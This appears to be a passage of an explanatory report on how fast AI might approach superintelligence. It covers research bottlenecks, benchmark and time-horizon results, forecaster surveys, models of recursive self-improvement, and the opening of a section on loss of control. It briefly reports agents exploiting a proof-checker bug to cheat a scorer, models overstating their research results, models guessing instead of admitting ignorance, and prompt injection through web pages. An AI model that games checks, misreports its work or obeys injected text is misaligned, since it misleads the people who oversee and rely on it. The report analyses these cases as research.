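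The copies also have to cooperate as well as the experts do. They can exchange information so fast that a single coordinator could deal with every worker directly, without layers of managers. But human groups gain a lot from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether copies of one model, given different instructions, can gain in the same way, and they think today's groups of agents benefit more from dividing up work than from real specialisation.

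People may be the slowest part of such a group. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees wrote more code and closed more sales as they adopted the tools, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As in Gwern's example of the trading firm, the copies would lose most of their speed advantage if they had to wait for people.

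### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues discuss several bottlenecks, each with something that might counter it, and regard the outcome as an open question in every case.

Developers may run out of high-quality human-written text later this decade, because their demand for it is growing faster than the supply. Models can generate more text, but a model trained naively on its own output tends to stagnate or get worse. A better method is to have a model use more computation on each problem and then train the next model on the improved answers, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. Models can also learn in simulations, as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. These methods work best in fields where a computer can check the quality of answers, so a data shortage would probably limit progress most in fields where it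 can't.

Money, chips and electricity could also run short. Revenue from AI can pay for the next data centre if it is large enough, and more efficient algorithms reduce the cost. But as clusters grow, chips can spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so ten times as many chips may do much less than ten times the work. Genewein and colleagues expect cost to be a major obstacle if progress depends on scaling alone, and a minor one if progress comes mostly from better methods.

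Neural networks may have limits that more computing power does not remove. A good text predictor adapts to whatever it reads, which may be why instructions hidden in a web page can hijack an agent. If so, the weakness is a side effect of the adaptability that makes the model useful. Models are also poor at recognising when they have too little knowledge to justify a risk. Genewein and colleagues note that these faults have eased somewhat as developers extended their methods, so fixing them may not require replacing neural networks.

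An inability to form new concepts may also limit present methods. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that models inherit concepts such as force and cause from human writing and cannot discover new ones by computation alone. To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as current models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model would arrive at general relativity.

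That is probably true, but no single person from Newton's time could have done it either. It took a whole society more than two centuries, with telescopes and laboratories. A fairer test would run many copies of the model for a long time and give them instruments. Lerchner's argument also relies on a disputed premise, that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. Even if he is right, a large group of human-level machines could get far ahead of people by using existing concepts faster. If he is wrong but new concepts need testing in the physical world, the speed of experiments would still limit progress.

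The last technical bottleneck is evaluation. To improve a system, developers need to know which version is better, and this is hard to tell when no person can do the task well enough to judge. In some fields, developers can test systems against each other. Chess programs, for example, long ago became too strong for people to measure, but engineers can rank them by having them play each other. General intelligence has no equivalent contest. Developers could test systems on an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but they might wait years for a result.

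AI agents can also cheat automatic scorers. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some agents protested, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. Paglieri and colleagues believe that the power to punish them could have contained the cheating, so AI might help to police its own tests, provided the honest agents stayed honest.

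Governments could also slow AI deliberately, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries makes that harder. Such a slowdown would not be evidence of how far present methods could go.

### What the best systems can do in late 2026

Mathematics has produced the most impressive results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according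 to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so this goes beyond machines catching up with experts. But Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work, and neither result required the machine to decide which problems were worth solving.

Models have also improved quickly on tests designed to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-3 gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules it must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched the test in March, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap between the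 two setups suggests that the software around a model can matter nearly as much as a new model.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Physical tasks are harder for these models but no longer out of reach. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The definition of superintelligence covers virtually all human activity, so a system that failed at a simulated chore about 40% of the time would be far from meeting it.

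The same model often guesses when it doesn't know a fact. In another Artificial Analysis test, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Genewein and colleagues trace the habit partly to training text, which has no labels for how certain each statement is. Gemini's low rate makes it unlikely that guessing is unavoidable in neural networks, though a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer more often.

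### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, compares models by the length of the tasks they can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

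*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when *t* = *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. If *b* = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only at tasks a quarter as long. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

The horizon has grown faster than even specialists expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon in January, at about five hours, and that she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, its successor, at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough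 to challenge the model.

METR (2026) calculated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, or nearly 11 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. At that pace, a model would reach a ten-year horizon in autumn 2028. If horizons doubled every four months instead, it would get there a year later. Even then, it would succeed only half the time at tasks that take one programmer ten years, and it would not have matched a decade of work by a whole research field.

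There is good reason to distrust such an extrapolation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago, so a trend line that includes it may make later progress look too easy.

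The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and staff may also give models harder tasks as the models improve.

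If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay each milestone by only five doublings, or 15 to 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The November data cover only a few months at each company, so they are better evidence that benchmarks overstate real ability than of how fast that ability is growing.

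### Fields where nobody can check the answer

Most of the strongest results come from fields where, as in Go, a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A choice of research direction is harder to score, because it may take years to prove right or wrong, and people may still disagree afterwards.

METR has begun to test work that takes more judgement. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

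So if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be only weak evidence that it could run a ministry well. It would still be some evidence, because a model that has learned in mathematics to notice its own mistakes and abandon a bad approach may do the same elsewhere. Human judges can also score work that a computer cannot, but a model trained to please them will learn little about the cases they get wrong.

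Fields can also become checkable. Most mathematicians still check proofs by reading them, but once a proof is translated into Lean, a computer can do much of that work. A good simulator might do the same for parts of chemistry or engineering. A simulator for diplomacy is hard to imagine, because each case is different and nobody can replay history with another decision.

The split affects how well a ladder can predict danger. Hacking is easy to check because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let users gain extra privileges, confirmed they were real and drafted repairs. Present methods could therefore produce a system that falls short of superintelligence but is far better than people at breaking into computers and has poor judgement about whether to do so.

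### What forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a demanding form of AGI for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Such a system would be well above the median person but below large groups of experts.

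The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't happen, their overall chance is nearer 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

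The panel was more cautious about task length than recent results justify. The median expert expected a model to reach 80% success at eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. While the survey was still open, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours within six months of the measurement. The experts may have been right to expect a slowdown, but for their 2030 forecast to hold, it would have had to start almost immediately.

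In Anthropic's surveys of August 2026, the company's staff expected AI to advance much further by 2030 than American adults did. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), which gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

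Anthropic's staff see the newest models first, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success, both of which could make them expect more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came three months after the respondents answered, has partly vindicated the staff. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few discoveries in any science have been sought for longer than this proof.

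The same pattern appears in public arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, opponents rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, agreed about the current technology but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Better benchmarks alone may therefore not resolve their disagreement.

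According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, pushed back their forecast dates for AGI during 2025 and then brought them forward again in 2026.

Older surveys show how quickly expert opinion can become outdated. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those who answered thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report those answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013. It asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. They remark that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever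 they are made. The 2040 date was 27 or 28 years away when their respondents gave it, and the 2026 panel's date was 24 years away, though for a harder milestone.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions, once they could do most professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median of 90% within 30 years. The most-cited AI researchers gave 50%, though only 29 of the 100 researchers in that group replied.

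## Could AI that improves AI reach superintelligence quickly?

The main reason to expect AI to far surpass people soon after matching them is recursive self-improvement, in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. Genewein and colleagues think this loop could in principle lead to faster-than-exponential progress.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument relies on a step Good left implicit, that the process can repeat.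 Each machine has to design a successor that is better at design than it is.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the argument out in premises in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. Unless something intervenes:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI will soon lead to AI+.
3. AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

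Chalmers's argument depends mostly on its third premise. By some definitions, AI has already reached human level or is close to it. Going slightly beyond that might take only more computing power or better methods, even if people did all the research. AI++ is much further off, and Chalmers relies on a chain of machines to reach it.

Even if every machine designs a better one, the machines may never become much better than the original. If each is 10% better than its designer, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as good as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the original. Chalmers rules out this outcome by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Whether that assumption is true and how long each machine takes to design the next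 are empirical questions.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers often describe the loop with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much present capability speeds up further improvement. When *A* doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^*r*.

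If *r* is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and *A* becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, so all three cases start at the same growth rate.

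| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 3⅓ | 13 | 28 | Infinite |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | – |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. Something will stop the growth before the date when the model predicts infinite capability, but the model only has to fit for a while. If growth stops only after capability has risen a thousandfold, the model will still have described the part that matters most.

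To explain where *r* comes from, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

In this version, *A* is efficiency, or how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is how productive each researcher is. *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast. *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the yearly percentage gain falls by 29% every time *A* doubles.

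With human researchers, progress therefore slows unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does the research, better AI provides the extra labour. If *C* is the computing power that runs the automated researchers, their total labour is *C* × *A*, and putting this in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If the company's stock of chips stays the same, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is explosive if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the extra labour more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

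If *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, then *r* = 1.3. Each time efficiency doubles, the automated workforce also doubles and does 1.74 times as much useful research. But further improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Efficiency therefore grows 23% faster, and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take 4.7 years.

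If ideas get harder to find faster, with *β* = 1.0, then *r* = 0.8. The workforce still does 1.74 times as much research after each doubling, but a given amount of research now produces half as much growth. The growth rate therefore falls by 13% with each doubling, and the next doubling takes 15% longer. Ten doublings take about 20 years. Nobody has measured *β* precisely enough to say which of these cases is closer to the truth.

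Many papers report the ratio *λ*/*β* instead of *r*. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. As with *r*, growth is explosive if the ratio exceeds 1. It is 1.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Ord points out that if *A* is efficiency, the amount of AI labour explodes while each automated researcher stays as intelligent as before. The best-studied model of an intelligence explosion therefore leaves out increases in intelligence. Ord regards its result as roughly a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

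### Each turn of the loop takes time

These equations assume that AI gets slightly better at research every second, but real improvement comes in steps. A better training method doesn't improve AI's research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord's main contribution is to account for this delay between generations of models, called the generation time, which makes a singularity much harder to reach.

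He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI who modelled an intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over the research behind this. The first doubling takes two years. The automated researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

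Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computers become infinitely fast. This happens only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If a generation can never take less than a month, the first five doublings take 3.875 years, and each later doubling takes a month. The table gives the speed of computers, relative to the start, for different minimum generation times.

| Shortest possible generation time | After 3.5 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
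|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | Infinite | – |
| One month | 8 times | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| Six months | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| Two years (no speed-up) | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |

With any lower limit, growth in this example eventually becomes exponential instead of reaching a singularity. After five years, computers are about 4,000 times as fast with a one-month minimum as with a six-month minimum.

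Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to keep rising without limit. If generation times shrink as slowly as 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows for ever. Only finitely many generations then fit into any finite period, so there is no singularity, however large the gain per generation. If the times shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, even a small fixed gain per generation produces one.

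Growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. Suppose each turn takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years. It never becomes infinite, but growth this fast would still worry anyone who had to keep the system under control. Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the default once one allows for the time each turn takes.

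How quickly an improvement loop can repeat depends on what the AI is improving. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

Experiments also set a minimum. Luuk models a more intelligent researcher as one who chooses better experiments but can't run any single experiment faster. If the choice is good with probability *b* and otherwise random, and a fraction *q* of the possible experiments are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

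*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*

A superintelligence with *b* = 0.9 progresses 4.8 times as fast as an ordinary researcher with *b* = 0.1 if one experiment in ten is useful, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. It can never progress more than nine times as fast, the ratio of the two values of *b*. But this assumes that the length of an experiment is fixed. In Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson observe that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper, so further improvements could also make them shorter. Ord accepts this but expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

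He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would first accelerate as AI took over from people and each cycle of improvement became shorter. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth would be exponential at a much higher rate, then level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year, which he considers dangerously fast.

### What the estimates say

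Eth and Davidson investigated whether better AI labour would outrun diminishing returns by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If both grow steadily, dividing the first growth rate by the second gives *λ*/*β*. For example, if efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, the ratio is 1.58. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which puts the ratio above 1. If so, fully automating AI research would cause an explosion without any new chips, and AI might become dramatically more capable within months.

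Later estimates are less favourable to an explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. That would mean some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

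Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. In his model, given the value he assumes for how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, the same number of chips has to cover more tasks.

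Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the returns to capability and 1.07 for the returns to efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he drew values for the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. That figure is best read as a sign of how little is known about the inputs, because it rises from 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could lower the 49% figure.

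*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop of AI improving AI is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. It multiplies the strengths of the loop's three links, from research to efficiency, from efficiency to capability, and from capability back to research. If the product exceeds 1, the loop sustains itself.

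Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their figures, the loop of AI improving AI would sustain itself if one extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, Claude models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if that figure is right and AI had made no difference in early 2025, the gain is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably lower.

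The conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop may already sustain itself. They also expect each point to add more to productivity as models improve, so a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough later.

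### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The biggest dispute is over computing power. AI companies use it to train models, run experiments and run the AI agents that do research. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If automated researchers multiplied but the number of chips stayed the same, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

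In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether computing power and research labour are substitutes, so that more thinking can replace experiments, or complements, so that each is of little use without the other. They found that the two are substitutes in their first model, but complements in a second that accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models researchers need to experiment on. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, depending on the model used.

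In one of the calculations in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), computing power accounts for two thirds of research output and labour for one third. Doubling the number of researchers with the same chips then raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. This cuts the effective returns to about a third, well below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. AI companies could run this experiment, but it would be expensive.

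The supply of chips could also limit how much better algorithms help. Some algorithmic improvements help only large models, so their benefits depend on having enough computing power to train one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising if computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

AI could also help produce more chips, though more slowly. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a 50% chance that improvements in software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for improvements in chip design and manufacturing technology, and 80% for building more chip factories. They call the paper a rough research note and express little confidence in its methods.

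In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine loops of this kind. Progress in one field helps research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation where all software research is automated but only 5% of research elsewhere, growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Ord's result still applies to the singularity itself, since each loop takes time. Adding chip factories to the model makes a sustained acceleration more likely, but also slower because factories take years to build.

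### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known general case for doubting that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an unusual prediction needs much stronger evidence than anyone has offered, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up all the others, and physical resources run out. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, performance has also risen only steadily while computing power has grown exponentially.

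Thorstad's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is strong, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings, while density doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times over the period. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. If AI had supplied the researchers and nothing else had held them up, this would have been more than enough for explosive growth. But the chip industry also needed increasingly expensive factories, so the problem of bottlenecks remains.

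His point about steady performance depends on the scale. Elo ratings in chess have risen roughly in a straight line, but a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and Ord sees no agreed way to decide which scale is right for intelligence. This weakens both the objection and any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially.

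Physical limits must eventually end growth, but the known limits are far above human level, so growth need not end soon. The bottlenecks are harder to dismiss, because even the people who have modelled them disagree about whether computing power is one. Thorstad is right that Good had no grounds for saying an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But Thorstad asks for the evidence needed to predict an explosion with confidence, and a government might reasonably prepare for one with much less evidence.

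### What happens when AI does AI research

Until recently, estimates of the loop relied mostly on data from past human research. AI companies now use agents for enough research to measure some of the loop directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. In October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

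In Tadepalli's model, AI that can do 23% of research tasks can at most double research output, however many copies a company runs. At 46%, the maximum is nearly five times the original output. OpenAI's figures don't quite measure this share, since staff choose which tasks to hand over and many research projects take far longer than four hours. But they do suggest that AI's share of the work is growing fast, which fits Tadepalli's view that a lack of capability probably won't limit the loop.

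Other evidence of faster research is harder to interpret. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but a METR experiment the year before found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a test that came closer to measuring research judgement, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

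Inventing something new has proved much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently devised, which the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

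Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from work that people had done but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study shows that an agent can carry out a whole project and still produce a result that experts reject.

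Agents have done much better when they could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault came with a score, so an agent could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Developers improve many parts of training in the same way, so the result is good evidence that AI can speed up some of the loop.

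Without a score, models have trouble recognising a good idea. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview makes better research decisions than people, but choosing the next step in a project may be easier than judging whether a project is worth doing.

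### What this means for the loop

The results fit a loop that is strong in some parts and weak in others. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a loop could produce a growth spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose two parts of training each use half the computing power, and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient but doesn't improve the other. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on the improved part then gains almost nothing, so progress depends on the part that AI can't yet improve.

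They also think AI progress is likely to accelerate in narrow skills before broad ones. AI could rapidly get better at the optimisation, programming and mathematics that AI research needs, while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to check. Such an intelligence explosion would not immediately produce superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because their definition covers virtually all tasks. It might do so later if the narrow system discovered, for instance, how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

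No current measurement can rule an intelligence explosion in or out. Ord shows that a self-improvement loop can look weak over a short period and take off later, or look strong and then stall, because the outcome depends on the whole course of growth. He therefore wants companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting faster.

Forecasts differ. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system arrived on time, people would no longer be the bottleneck, but the supply of chips and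 the time it takes to train a new model would still limit progress.

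## Would people lose control of a superintelligence?

The top tier of the ladder assumes that nobody could control a superintelligence. Being very capable doesn't necessarily make a system uncontrollable, so this claim needs its own argument.

Two mathematicians predicted a loss of control long before anyone could build such a machine. In 1951 Alan Turing expected AI to take control from people eventually. Less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody would be able to stop them, as ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Bostrom supplied much of the modern argument, and MIRI gives its starkest version in *The Problem*, which it posted on its website in February 2025. The argument has four steps:

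1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
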